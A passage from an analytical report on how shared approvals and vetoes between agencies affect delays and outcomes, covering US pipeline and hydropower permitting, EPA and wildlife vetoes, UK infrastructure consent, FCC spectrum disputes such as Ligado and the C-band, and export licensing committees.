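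Early evaluations came out in December 2022 and mostly concern the administrative system. *How do stakeholders view the EU Clinical Trials Regulation* (Sudhop and Krafft, 2022), written from Germany's two medicines regulators, stresses how much depends on the portal, which took more than seven years to develop. *First experiences with the implementation of EU Regulation 536/2014 (CTR)*, written from the perspective of academic researchers, concludes that the system needs further improvement and that countries had not yet harmonised their requirements. Eleven months was too soon for a fair comparison with the old 152 days, and applicants could still use the old procedure during that first year, so those who tried the new one were not a typical group.

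Later comparisons of approval times or trial numbers have other problems. The regulation took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so no member state can serve as a comparison group, and the years just before it were pandemic years. The regulation also changed much more than how states share decisions. For example, it requires trial records to be kept for 25 years and a summary to be published for lay readers. If academic researchers now run fewer trials, the extra paperwork could be the cause.

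There is also no baseline for safety. Sponsors must now report serious breaches of the rules, but because this duty was new, a rise in reports after 2022 would not show that trials had become more dangerous. The opt-out offers a better test, because when one country refuses a trial on safety grounds and others allow it, the outcomes for participants in those other countries are evidence of whether the objection was sound. American hospitals produced the same kind of evidence for decades, whenever one ethics board rejected a trial that others had accepted.

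## Infrastructure permits: how long shared approval takes and how often vetoes are used

FERC licenses hydropower dams in the United States and approves gas pipelines that cross state lines. Other agencies have more power over dam licences than over pipeline approvals, so the two can be compared within one commission. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made FERC the lead agency for pipelines. FERC sets the schedule for every federal permit a pipeline needs, writes the review that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires, and keeps a single record for the courts. It also leads on hydropower, but other agencies can write binding conditions into the licence.

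If a dam is in a national forest, the agency that manages the forest can set license conditions to protect it. The Secretaries of the Interior and Commerce can require passages for fish. Ann Miles, who then ran the energy projects office at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told Congress that the commission sometimes finds that these conditions don't meet its own licensing standard but must include them anyway (*Testimony of Ann F. Miles*, 2015).

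### Pipelines take months and dams take years

GAO's *Pipeline Permitting* (2013) calculated the pipeline times below from public records, because FERC did not track them. The hydropower times come from *An Examination of the Hydropower Licensing and Federal Authorization Process* (Levine, Pracheil and colleagues, 2021), a study by two national laboratories. All four times are averages for approved projects.

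| Permit | When the clock starts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with early FERC review | Start of the early review | 558 days (1.5 years) |
| Pipeline without early review | Application | 225 days (0.6 years) |
| Hydropower, original licence | Notice of intent to apply | 5.0 years |
| Hydropower, renewed licence | Notice of intent to apply | 7.6 years |

The first and third rows are the most comparable because both periods start before the application. In those rows, an original hydropower licence took more than three times as long as a pipeline approval.

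Other agencies cause some of the difference. According to Miles, about a third of the hydropower applications pending in 2015 were waiting for other agencies' approvals, sometimes for years after FERC's staff had finished their own work. Turpin (2026), who now runs the same office, says in *Written Testimony of Terry L. Turpin* that FERC generally cannot control the timing of those approvals. However, a lead agency has an interest in blaming the others, and by Miles's figure about two-thirds of the applications were waiting for something else.

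Dams are also harder to judge because they change rivers that people use for fishing, irrigation, recreation and drinking water. Congress requires FERC to give these uses equal consideration with power generation. Levine and colleagues found no such standard in the law on pipelines. They also counted up to 11 federal agencies involved in a hydropower licence, compared with five or six in Norway.

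Renewals took 2.6 years longer than original licences, although the same agencies hold the same powers over both. Levine and colleagues think that developers seeking an original licence pick easier sites. About 90% of those developers give up before they get one, so the five-year average for original licences leaves out most attempts. The operator of an existing dam can keep selling electricity during the review and has less reason to hurry. Idaho Power applied in 2003 to renew its licence for the Hells Canyon dams, which supply nearly 30% of its customers' demand. A draft environmental review for the dams was announced only in June 2022, and FERC's statement on its release concedes that the process "has taken too long". If differences between sites can add 2.6 years under identical rules, they could explain much of the 3.5-year gap between dams and pipelines.

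Getting a licence doesn't guarantee that a project will be built. By Turpin's count, FERC has issued 70 original licences for new hydropower facilities since fiscal year 2013, but only 11 of those facilities are operating. Another 17 licences have ended, and most of the remaining developers haven't told FERC whether or when they will build.

### What the 2005 law did for pipelines

Before the law, pipeline approvals took longer after the company applied. GAO's *Natural Gas* (1991) reviewed 125 approved applications and found a median of 331 days, with 40% taking more than a year. Miles says that after 2005 FERC acted on 92% of natural gas applications within a year. Part of that gain comes from counting only the time after filing, since FERC now does much of its work on large projects before the company files. GAO's 558 days include that early work. The 1991 figures are also too old to show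 what would have happened without the law.

The law did less for the other agencies' permits. FERC used its new power to give those agencies 90 days after its environmental review to decide. The INGAA Foundation, the pipeline industry's research foundation, then paid a law firm to survey companies about 51 projects from before and after the law. According to its report, *Expedited Federal Authorization of Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines*, the share of these permits that came late rose from 7.7% to 28%, and the share at least 90 days late from 3.4% to 19.5%. If a pipeline needs three such permits and each is on time or late independently of the others, the chance that all three arrive on time falls from 79% to 37%.

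The study found no causal link between the law and the delays. The companies that answered wanted tougher deadlines, and the "before" figure presumably applies a deadline that did not yet exist. Still, the result resembles what happened with electric transmission lines, where putting the Department of Energy in the lead did not let it speed up the other agencies. A company whose permit is late can petition a federal appeals court, but few have done so. Companies most often attributed delays to conflict between two agencies, and less often to causes such as too few or poorly trained staff and changes to their own plans.

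The foundation wanted Congress either to treat a missed deadline as approval or to let FERC approve in the late agency's place. For hydropower, Miles suggested a milder change, downgrading late conditions to recommendations, but she also warned that hurried agencies might impose stricter conditions than they would with more time. The Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Natural Gas Pipelines* (2020) warns that agencies under a deadline might also refuse permits simply because they could not finish an adequate review.

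### The state certificate that can stop a pipeline

Even with FERC in the lead, a state can block a pipeline on its own. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a project that may discharge into a state's waters cannot get its federal licence until the state certifies that it will meet water quality standards. The state can also add conditions, which FERC must adopt. If the state doesn't act within a year, it loses these powers. In practice the process can take longer than a year. Miles describes applicants withdrawing and refiling their requests to restart the clock, and agencies delaying its start by calling the applicant's information inadequate.

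The Constitution pipeline shows how long one refusal can hold up a project. The $683 million pipeline would have carried gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania to markets in the Northeast. The company applied to FERC in June 2013, and FERC approved the pipeline in 2014 on condition that it obtained the state certificates or proof that the states had waived them, according to FERC (2019). New York refused its certificate in 2016. FERC at first sided with New York, then ruled in August 2019 that the state had waived its right to refuse by taking too long. The developer, Williams, still cancelled the project the next year. Law360's *2nd Circ. Kills All Approvals For $683M NY Pipeline* reports that a federal appeals court then threw out FERC's approvals.

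Williams tried again in December 2025, asking FERC to reissue the approval and reaffirm that New York had waived its right to a say, and New York objected the following month (E&E News, 2026, *New York objects to Constitution gas pipeline project*). The state was still fighting the project in October, by then against the Trump administration as well (King, 2026, *The Trump administration wants to revive the Constitution Pipeline*). The pipeline is still unbuilt thirteen years after the first application, so nobody can check whether New York was right about the damage to its streams.

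States also change their minds. New York certified another Williams pipeline, the Northeast Supply Enhancement project, in November 2025. FERC had approved it in 2019, but that approval lapsed after earlier refusals of the water permits, according to S&P Global. Unless the plans or the evidence had changed, either the refusals or the later approval was a mistake. An appeals court rejected a challenge to New York's certificate in August 2026, but a different appeals court struck down New Jersey's certificate for the same pipeline in September, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *3rd Circuit Vacates NJ Water Permit for NESE Pipeline Project* (2026). A court can therefore strike down an agency's approval even after every agency has approved the project.

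FERC commissioner LaCerte (2026) says in *Written Testimony of David LaCerte* that states withhold certificates to block projects for political reasons, and he wants Congress to narrow the law. Hydropower case studies by Levine and colleagues suggest less obstruction. In those cases, states finished 64% of certificates on time, though 17% took longer than two years. Some states told them that they had given up their right to review projects, partly because they lacked money or staff and partly because other reviews covered the same issues.

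### Vetoes that agencies almost never cast

Some American agencies have a formal veto but rarely use it. The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to dump dredged or fill material in wetlands and other waters. Since 1972 the EPA has been able to overrule the Corps if the damage to fisheries, wildlife, drinking water or recreation would be unacceptable. The EPA used this power for only the fourteenth time in January 2023, when it blocked the Pebble mine in Alaska, according to its *Final Determination, Pebble Deposit Area, Southwest Alaska* (2023).

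The Corps authorizes about 74,000 activities a year, according to EPA's *Veto Authority*. If that rate had held since 1972, there would have been about one veto for every 270,000 activities, though many of them are presumably too minor for anyone to consider vetoing. To block a permit, the EPA has to open a public process and justify its findings, and it may then face years in court. The Pebble case was still in litigation in April 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Bristol Bay and the Pebble Mine* (2026). The law professors Blumm and Mering suggest that the EPA has held back partly because it is so unusual for one federal agency to overrule another.

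Wildlife agencies use their power even more rarely. The Endangered Species Act requires consultations in which the nearest thing to a veto is a finding that a project would threaten a species' survival. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined more than 88,000 consultations that the US Fish and Wildlife Service recorded over seven years and found that no such finding had stopped a project.

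The study responded to claims that the law destroys jobs and holds up development, and the count is strong evidence against those claims. It is much weaker evidence about whether the law protects species. Li, quoted in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act are not based on reality* (2015), asked why the service had "virtually ceased" to find that any project threatened a species. Perhaps none of the projects was that harmful, or agencies fixed the harmful ones during the consultation. The service may also have become reluctant to say no.

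### How an unused veto changes projects

A developer who expects a veto can change the plan before filing it, and the veto then never appears in the records. Suppose 100 developers each have a project worth 100 units, and each project has a feature that an agency dislikes. The cost of removing the feature varies evenly between developers from 0 to 100 units. If the feature stays, the agency vetoes the project with a known probability, so a developer will remove it whenever that costs less than the expected loss from a veto.

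| Chance of a veto if unchanged | Developers who change their plans | Developers who file unchanged | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9 |

The agency casts nine vetoes in both the first and last cases, although its threat changes nine times as many projects in the last. A record with no vetoes could mean that everyone ignores the threat or that nobody is willing to test it. The number of vetoes alone therefore can't show whether the veto power matters. The example assumes that developers know how the agency will react and that a change satisfies it completely. If developers were less certain, some would file bad plans and have them vetoed, and others would drop good ones.

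Earlier evidence is consistent with this. On the European lead-country route for medicines, most failed applications seem never to have reached a formal dispute. Much of the bargaining over American energy permits also happens before the application. Miles told Congress that pipeline companies and agencies use this period to discuss anything that could lead to delay or refusal, and that agencies' advice is most valuable then. Some of the 90% of original hydropower applicants who give up must have foreseen conditions they could not afford, but Levine and colleagues say nobody knows how many.

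The threat of a veto can also deter projects that deserved approval. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2025) wrote to the EPA asking it to stop using its wetland veto before or after the Corps's own decision. CEI argues that the power has a "chilling effect" on Pebble and other projects because investors fear a late reversal. That is plausible, particularly as the EPA can act even after the Corps has issued a permit. But the letter includes no count of abandoned projects, and projects that were never proposed leave no record.

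Consultations on marine species show more clearly what a second agency adds. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, analysed all 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded from 2000 to 2017. The agency proposing the action and the fisheries service agreed on its likely effects 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the proposing agency predicted less harm than the fisheries service did in 71% of cases, or about 3,700 actions (15% of the total).

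A count of refusals alone would miss those corrections. However, the study treats the fisheries service's judgement as correct, and the service might sometimes exaggerate. Checking this would require following the species afterwards. Still, the pattern suggests that the two agencies' errors differed considerably, which is what makes a second review worthwhile.

### Fast tracks, page limits and lead agencies

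Congress has tried several times to speed up these reviews by strengthening coordination while leaving most of the other agencies' powers in place. A 2015 highway law, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, set up a fast track for large projects. A council of senior officials oversees the fast track, the agencies agree on a timetable for each project, and a public website shows whether they are meeting it. The law also gave opponents less time to sue.

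The Federal Permitting Dashboard makes delays easier to see but does not remove their causes. In its entry for one hydropower licence, *Non-Federal Hydropower Licenses* explains that FERC's decision depends on the final environmental review, a consultation on historic sites and, where the law requires it, the state water certificate. The target dates also depend on the developer correcting faults in its application. Developers choose whether to apply for the fast track, so a simple comparison with other projects would mix the programme's effect with differences between the developers who join and those who don't.

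Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. When several federal agencies are involved, one must take the lead, and the agencies should produce a single document. A full environmental impact statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project, and should take no more than two years. The limits for a shorter assessment are 75 pages and one year. An applicant can go to court if an agency misses its deadline.

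These limits apply to the environmental review and not to the permits that other laws require. An agency can also meet a deadline by doing more of the work before the official period begins. For example, FERC's newer hydropower licensing process settles disputes over studies before the application is filed and then follows a strict schedule. Levine and colleagues found that licensing took 2.6 years after filing under this process, against 4.2 years under the traditional one. Measured from the first notice, the averages were 6.0 and 6.9 years, and the difference was not statistically significant. The total time was much more predictable under the newer process, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years against 4.0, which helps developers arrange financing.

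The effect of the 2023 law will be hard to isolate because other changes followed so quickly. A review that started as soon as the law passed and used its full two years would have ended in June 2025, just after the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* narrowed what NEPA reviews must cover. LaCerte says FERC has begun to change its reviews in response. In a June 2026 pipeline approval, FERC dropped the separate analysis of cumulative effects, meaning a project's impact combined with that of other projects.

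Congress changed the law again in late 2026. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in November, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. President Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) describes it as speeding up approval for everything from data centres to wind farms while weakening several environmental and historic preservation laws. Unions and the clean energy industry supported it, and environmental and tribal groups opposed it.

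### One consent in the UK

The UK went further than the United States by creating a single consent for major projects such as power stations and large roads, under the Planning Act 2008. The government sets out the need for each type of infrastructure in a national policy statement. The Planning Inspectorate examines each project against that statement on behalf of the Secretary of State, the minister responsible.

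The system worked well at first, according to the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government. But the average time to consent rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years. Over the same period, the share of decisions that opponents challenged in court rose from a long-term average of 10% to 58%. The single consent was in force throughout, so reducing the number of approvals did not prevent delays from returning.

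One cause of the delay was that the policy statements were not kept up to date, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *A new report looks at how to speed up consenting*. Outdated statements leave applicants and inspectors unsure which policy applies, and the commission recommended updating them more regularly. Court challenges come after consent, so the time they take is on top of the 4.2 years. Fear of a lawsuit may still lead developers to spend longer on consultation and paperwork before consent.

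In *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth*, the commission aimed to return approval times quickly to two and a half years and eventually cut them to about two. In January 2025 the government proposed updating the statements every five years and sparing developers from consulting repeatedly on the same matters, but neither change would alter who decides.

### Agencies, lawsuits and staff

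*Getting Infrastructure Built* (Liscow, 2025), which examines why American projects are so slow and expensive, proposes judging a permitting system by the executive branch's power to decide and its capacity to plan. Every veto held by another body reduces the power to decide, but the number of agencies is not itself a criterion. A government could therefore cut the number of agencies and see little improvement if courts could still reopen its decisions or if it lacked the staff to plan well.

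Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, calls NEPA a significant contributor to delay and cost, and proposes less litigation after a decision in exchange for fuller and more inclusive planning before it. The British figures fit the view that lawsuits contribute to delay, since lawsuits multiplied in a system with a single consent, but they don't prove it, because the policy statements were ageing at the same time.

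*State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2024) concentrates on the government's own ability to get things built. The hydropower study supports that emphasis. Developers, regulators and campaigners alike complained to Levine and colleagues about overstretched offices and staff turnover, which often meant that new officials took over halfway through a review. The pipeline companies also blamed poor staffing, though they put conflict between agencies first.

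These explanations overlap, because every additional agency needs its own trained staff and gives opponents another decision to challenge in court. A project involving eleven agencies is also likely to be complicated. To isolate the effect of the number of agencies, researchers would need to compare similar projects that face different numbers of vetoes by accident, for example because one route crosses a state line. None of the studies here does this. The evidence suggests only that sharing a decision slows projects most when other agencies lack the staff to respond, when missing a deadline has no consequences, or when courts can undo the result.

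### What happened to the rivers and species

There is little evidence that slower permitting leads to a better environment. In *Getting Infrastructure Built*, Liscow judges American environmental outcomes "not particularly good" for a system so slow and costly. That judgement covers the whole system, so it doesn't show whether fewer vetoes would make outcomes better or worse.

Hydropower licences record what the agencies obtained. Of the environmental measures that Levine and colleagues collected, 48% were meant to protect species through steps such as fish passages, 29% governed water flows and 23% had other purposes, such as recreation. Negotiated settlements were associated with longer reviews, but Levine and colleagues also credit them with benefits that might not otherwise have happened, including fish passage at several dams in one river system. These totals show what operators agreed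 to do, and measuring the benefit would require counts of fish before and after.

False refusals can also harm the environment. Blocking a wind farm or hydropower dam may keep a coal plant running, so a veto that protects a river can worsen air pollution elsewhere. The agency responsible for the river has no duty to consider that pollution.

The new American law will test some of this. Brown (2026), in *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*, reports that it is likely to disrupt protections for endangered species and the role of tribes and the public in decisions. Unlike the hospital ethics boards and the European trial regulators, the wildlife agencies have years of records from before the change. Researchers could check whether the fisheries service still finds more harm than the proposing agency in about 15% of its cases. If that share falls, they would have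 to find out whether projects had become safer or reviewers had stopped objecting.

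## Radio spectrum disputes: cases where one agency approved over another's objection

A US pipeline needs a signature from every agency that holds a veto. A company that wants a licence to transmit radio signals generally needs approval only from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), even if the military or the aviation regulator believes the signals will endanger its equipment. (Security agencies have a separate say when the company is foreign-owned.) Spectrum disputes therefore offer a rare chance to see what happens after one agency approves something that another has formally opposed.

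Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals, and governments divide it into bands for different uses. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, and a powerful transmitter can also disrupt sensitive receivers in a neighbouring band. The FCC, an independent commission, licenses companies and state and local governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office in the Commerce Department, assigns frequencies to federal agencies and presents their views to the FCC. According to NTIA (2022), the FCC is the exclusive regulator of non-federal use, and only NTIA can authorize federal use.

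The FCC and NTIA can't overrule each other. NTIA can't cancel a company's licence, and the FCC can't order the Air Force to retune a radar. When a private transmitter would affect a federal receiver, the FCC acts much like a lead agency with a duty to consult. But the agencies it consults keep control of their own equipment and may be able to make its approval useless.

### Agreements without a tie-breaker

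NTIA oversees a committee of federal agencies, formed in 1922, that comments on FCC proposals that might cause interference. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) examined this committee and the written agreements between the FCC and NTIA. The agreements encouraged consensus between them whenever possible, but GAO found no clear process for cases where they couldn't agree.

In August 2022 the FCC and NTIA signed a new agreement, the first update in 20 years. Their heads now meet every quarter to plan spectrum use, according to TLP's *FCC and NTIA Sign Spectrum Coordination Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). The law had required only two meetings a year. More meetings should bring objections out sooner, but the agreement left each agency in sole charge of its own spectrum users.

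Most coordination is routine. An NTIA official told GAO that federal users received 92,000 frequency assignments in 2024, and GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026) found that the Defense Department generally followed good practice when requesting its assignments. The department did less well in a major study, finished in 2023, of whether companies could share a band it uses for radar, and did not make clear to them whether or how it would use their input. GAO urged NTIA in 2022 to plan such changes in spectrum use with schedules and risk assessments, but NTIA had not done so by January 2026.

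### Ligado and satellite navigation

Ligado Networks, a satellite company, wanted to build a network of ground transmitters on frequencies close to those of the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a strong signal on a nearby frequency can overwhelm a receiver. The dispute began under one of Ligado's predecessors, SkyTerra. Both sides submitted test results, and the FCC granted SkyTerra a waiver in March 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Interference Issues*.

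Ligado later cut the planned power of its transmitters by 99.3%, and the FCC required a 23-megahertz gap between Ligado's signals and those of GPS, according to CSIS's *What the FCC Ligado Approval Means for U.S. Military Systems*. NTIA still filed objections for the executive branch in December 2019 and April 2020. On 20 April 2020 the FCC unanimously approved the network, with conditions meant to protect GPS. Opponents included the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security and the Interior, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FCC-Approved Ligado Network and Potential Technical Issues for DOD Use* (2020).

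The agencies disagreed partly about what counts as harm. A government study had set limits on how much power GPS receivers could tolerate from a neighbouring band, and Ligado's signals would exceed them. The FCC still concluded that its conditions would prevent harmful interference. A voting rule determines whose definition prevails, but it can't resolve the disagreement.

The Defense Department also relied on a statute that forbids its Secretary to agree to restrictions on GPS that would harm military users, but that statute gives the Secretary no power over an FCC licence. NTIA had to petition the FCC to withdraw the approval, like any aggrieved company. It complained that the FCC had shown NTIA's executive branch partners "insufficient deference". The FCC refused to put its order on hold.

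Congress ordered a technical review from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which reported in September 2022. The reviewers agreed with the FCC that most commercial GPS receivers would cope with Ligado's signals. They also found, as the military had warned, that some older high-precision receivers and some satellite terminals used by the Defense Department would not.

Ligado never built the ground network it had won approval for. It sued the government in October 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. It says secret Defense Department systems block its use of the band. Neenan's *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department* (2026) reports that the company raised its claim to $50 billion in September 2026. Neenan's *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked the court in late October to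 dismiss the case, arguing that a spectrum licence carries no property right and that the government need not pay licensees for occupying their airwaves.

A joint veto would have prevented little interference here, because the network did not open anyway. But Ligado's investors would have learned in 2020 that the network had been refused, and the Defense Department would have had to take responsibility for refusing it. If Ligado's allegations are true, the department got the effect of a veto without having to justify one. If the Justice Department's argument also succeeds, other federal agencies could do the same to any licence at no cost, and an FCC approval would be worth much less wherever they object. However, a formal veto would probably have stopped a modified network too, even in places where it would have done no harm.

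### The first C-band launch

The C-band is a range of frequencies that satellite companies long used to deliver television. In March 2020 the FCC adopted rules to move those companies into the upper part of the band and sell the lower part for 5G mobile service. The auction raised more than $81 billion, the most of any US spectrum auction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026). The mobile companies paid another $9.7 billion to compensate the satellite companies and clear the band quickly.

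The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worried about radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height by bouncing signals off the ground. Pilots depend on them when landing in poor visibility. Altimeters use frequencies 220 megahertz above the band the FCC sold, but some also pick up strong signals from outside their own band, which could produce a misleading reading.

The FAA's concerns changed the mobile companies' plans only after the auction. The companies postponed their launch into January 2022 and then limited their transmission power around certain airports. The FAA restricted some low-visibility landings and required airlines to fit filters or replace altimeters. The companies' voluntary limits run until 1 January 2028, almost seven years after they won the licences.

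The Congressional Research Service account includes no accident caused by 5G interference. That doesn't show whether the FAA was right, because the restrictions meant that unmodified altimeters were never exposed to the network at full power near those airports.

If the FAA had held a veto, it would have had to state its terms before the companies committed their money. But it might have refused approval until airlines had better altimeters, which it does not expect to be available before 2028. A problem near airports could then have delayed a national network for six years. A veto held by NTIA, which represents federal users at the FCC, would have protected aircraft only if NTIA understood and passed on the FAA's warnings. Congress had enough doubt on that point to order an audit in 2024 of how the FAA communicates aviation concerns to NTIA.

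### The upper C-band, with both agencies working in parallel

In July 2025 Congress told the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz of the upper C-band within two years. This band lies even closer to the frequencies altimeters use. This time the two agencies wrote their rules at the same time.

| Date | FCC | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Asks for comments on opening the band | |
| November 2025 | Proposes to auction 100 to 180 megahertz | |
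| January 2026 | | Proposes that all radio altimeters must tolerate signals from neighbouring bands |
| July 2026 | Adopts rules to auction 160 megahertz | Sets deadlines for upgrading altimeters |
| October 2026 | Proposes rebates for the upgrades | |
| April 2027 | Auction due to open | |
| December 2030 | Service may begin in the 75 largest markets | |

The FAA's proposal tied its main deadline to the date the FCC would let the new service begin, so that large airliners would have new altimeters by then. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission had worked "in close coordination with other agencies, including the FAA" (Forrester, 2026, *FCC confirms C-band auction*). The FCC chose 160 megahertz, which leaves a 60-megahertz gap below the altimeters, compared with 40 under its largest proposal. Under the final rules, smaller markets must wait until July 2031 (Forrester, 2026).

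Money helped settle the dispute. The FAA put the cost of new altimeters at $4.5 billion, less than 6% of what the lower band sold for. Until then, the FCC had used relocation payments only for users of the band it was selling, not for users of adjacent bands. Under the proposal, mobile companies would help pay for the altimeter upgrades (Ryan 2026, *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*).

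As of early December 2026, the plan was on schedule. The auction opens on 27 April 2027 and the legal deadline is 4 July, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. Neenan's *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (2026) reports that the satellite operators estimate moving again will cost them $4.33 billion. Foreign airlines have a smaller grievance, which is that the FCC has offered rebates only to domestic airlines even though the FAA's proposal covered many foreign aircraft.

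A joint veto would probably have changed little, because the FAA obtained most of what it could have demanded with one. It also kept its power over aircraft, so it can restrict landings again if airlines haven't fitted the new altimeters by December 2030. The dispute came earlier than last time, but nobody will know for four years whether the agencies settled it. A veto would have mattered if the FAA had insisted on finished altimeters before the auction, because waiting for them would have broken Congress's deadline. In January 2026 the technical standard for the altimeters was not due until early 2027, and the FAA was asking for it sooner.

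### Settling objections before anyone pays

Delay costs a company much more once it has paid for its spectrum. If the winners of the first C-band auction could have earned 5% a year on their $81 billion, each month with the whole network idle would have cost them about $340 million. A year of delay would have cost about $4 billion, nearly as much as the altimeter upgrades.

But the government has a reason to leave objections unresolved. The same Congressional Research Service report cites evidence that permission to use full power helped push up prices in the first C-band auction, and Congress is counting on auction income to meet its budget targets. Suppose a licence is worth 100 units at full power and 80 with limits near airports, and each outcome is equally likely. If the agencies settle the question before the auction, bidders pay either 100 or 80, an average of 90. If the agencies leave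 it open, and limits imposed after the auction cost the winner another 5 units in delay, a bidder who understands the odds will offer 87.5, but one who expects full power will offer 100.

Leaving an objection unresolved therefore raises more money at auction only if bidders don't expect the objection. After 2022 they presumably would, so the Treasury, the airlines and the mobile companies all now stand to gain from an early settlement.

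Raising an objection early is not enough to prevent a long dispute. NTIA told the FCC about the risks to GPS months before the Ligado decision, and the dispute continued for years after the approval. In the upper C-band, unlike in the Ligado case, new equipment could fix the problem and the buyers could afford it. Congress had also set a deadline that forced both agencies to keep moving. The Benton Institute's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* proposes that officials resolve interference disputes at a technical level, before they become political, and that Congress pay for the analysis. This would have helped with altimeters, but it might have done less for Ligado, where the technical staff disagreed about what they were measuring.

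An early deadline can also force agencies to decide before they have the evidence. When the FCC proposed its upper C-band rules, aviation and mobile companies were still discussing how much stray signal the new transmitters could emit. An agency that cannot object after the deadline may object to everything, much as rushed agencies might refuse pipeline permits they haven't had time to review.

These cases can't show how often approval over an objection goes wrong. They are well known because the agencies fought in public, while a typical disagreement is settled in a committee and gets little attention. A better sample would be every FCC decision that a federal agency opposed, but GAO gives no such count. The 92,000 assignments are a poor substitute because most are routine requests from federal users. As with other permits, even a full count of opposed decisions would miss plans that companies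 dropped because they expected an objection. The two C-band cases also aren't independent, because the agencies had learned from the first by the time they began the second. That experience, or the rebates, could explain the smoother process in 2026 as well as working in parallel does.

At least one band was transferred quickly. In 2018, NTIA chose 100 megahertz of federal spectrum around 3.5 gigahertz to study, and the FCC had finished auctioning it by 2022.

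### Giving the military a right to block

Since 1999 the military has had a limited power of concurrence. Before the Defense Department moves from a band in which it is the main user to another, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Commerce must certify that the new band will restore the essential capabilities the military would lose. The law does not cover companies in neighbouring bands, so it would not have helped the military against Ligado.

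Congress went further in July 2025, when it barred the FCC from auctioning two bands until the end of September 2034. More than 120 types of military radar use the first, at 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz. The second, at 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz, carries military satellite communications and links for air traffic control and space missions. Congress imposed this ban itself and gave no agency a veto, so the Pentagon could not release either band by dropping its objections.

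The Congressional Research Service expected the ban to give the government time to study whether companies could share the bands. By June 2026, according to GAO, the ban had instead led the government to stop its follow-up study of the lower band. When a refusal ends the research meant to test it, the refusal could easily stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would have created a true veto. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the bill prohibited changes to military systems in the two bands unless the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certified that the military would lose no capability. The 1999 law requires only that the military be able to recover its essential capabilities elsewhere. Under the Senate's test, a small loss to the military would have outweighed any gain to everyone else. As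 the earlier arithmetic showed, an agency that counts only one kind of harm will use a veto too often.

The White House opposed the provision. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for spectrum, objected that it would let military officers block decisions by civilian officials. He insisted that it went far beyond consultation: "No, this is a veto" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Sounds Alarm on NDAA Amendment That Undermines Spectrum Pipeline*). Congress left it out of the final bill (Cole, *Pentagon Spectrum Veto Left Out Of Defense Bill*, 2025). The Senate's bill for the following year calls only for notice when military systems move out of certain frequencies (Office of Sen. Deb Fischer, *Fischer Secures Key Provisions in NDAA to Bolster National Defense*).

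Sharing a band can avoid the choice between approval and refusal. In a band around 3.6 gigahertz, the Navy has priority and companies use the frequencies when it doesn't need them. Sensors detect military radar, and an automated system keeps other users from interfering with it. The FCC raised more than $4.5 billion by auctioning licences in the band. The Defense Department's 2023 study treated this as a possible model for the radar band that Congress later closed, but only with a faster and more capable system run by the department itself.

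## Export licences and foreign investment: committees of security agencies

After the FCC approved Ligado's network, the departments that objected could only ask the FCC to change its mind. In export licensing, objecting departments can take a dispute higher, in principle as far as the President. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export many "dual-use" goods, civilian products that also have military uses, such as advanced chips. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application.

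### How a dispute moves up

President Clinton set out the export licensing procedure in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). Congress wrote the order's timelines into law in 2018, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a CSIS survey of technology exporters.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
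| Commerce checks the application and refers it | Commerce, if no referral is needed | 9 |
| Other departments make recommendations | Commerce, if nobody disagrees | 30 |
| Operating Committee, made up of career officials | The chair, a Commerce employee | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy, at assistant secretary level | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet members | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
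| President | The President | 5 to appeal |

The days add up to 90, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. But the limit doesn't count time spent waiting for an applicant to answer questions, checking a foreign buyer, or consulting other governments, so a licence can lawfully take much longer.

Under the order, a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days "shall be deemed to have no objection". The same applies to a department that objects without giving reasons and citing the law it relies on. A department that lacks evidence can pause its 30 days by asking for the missing information.

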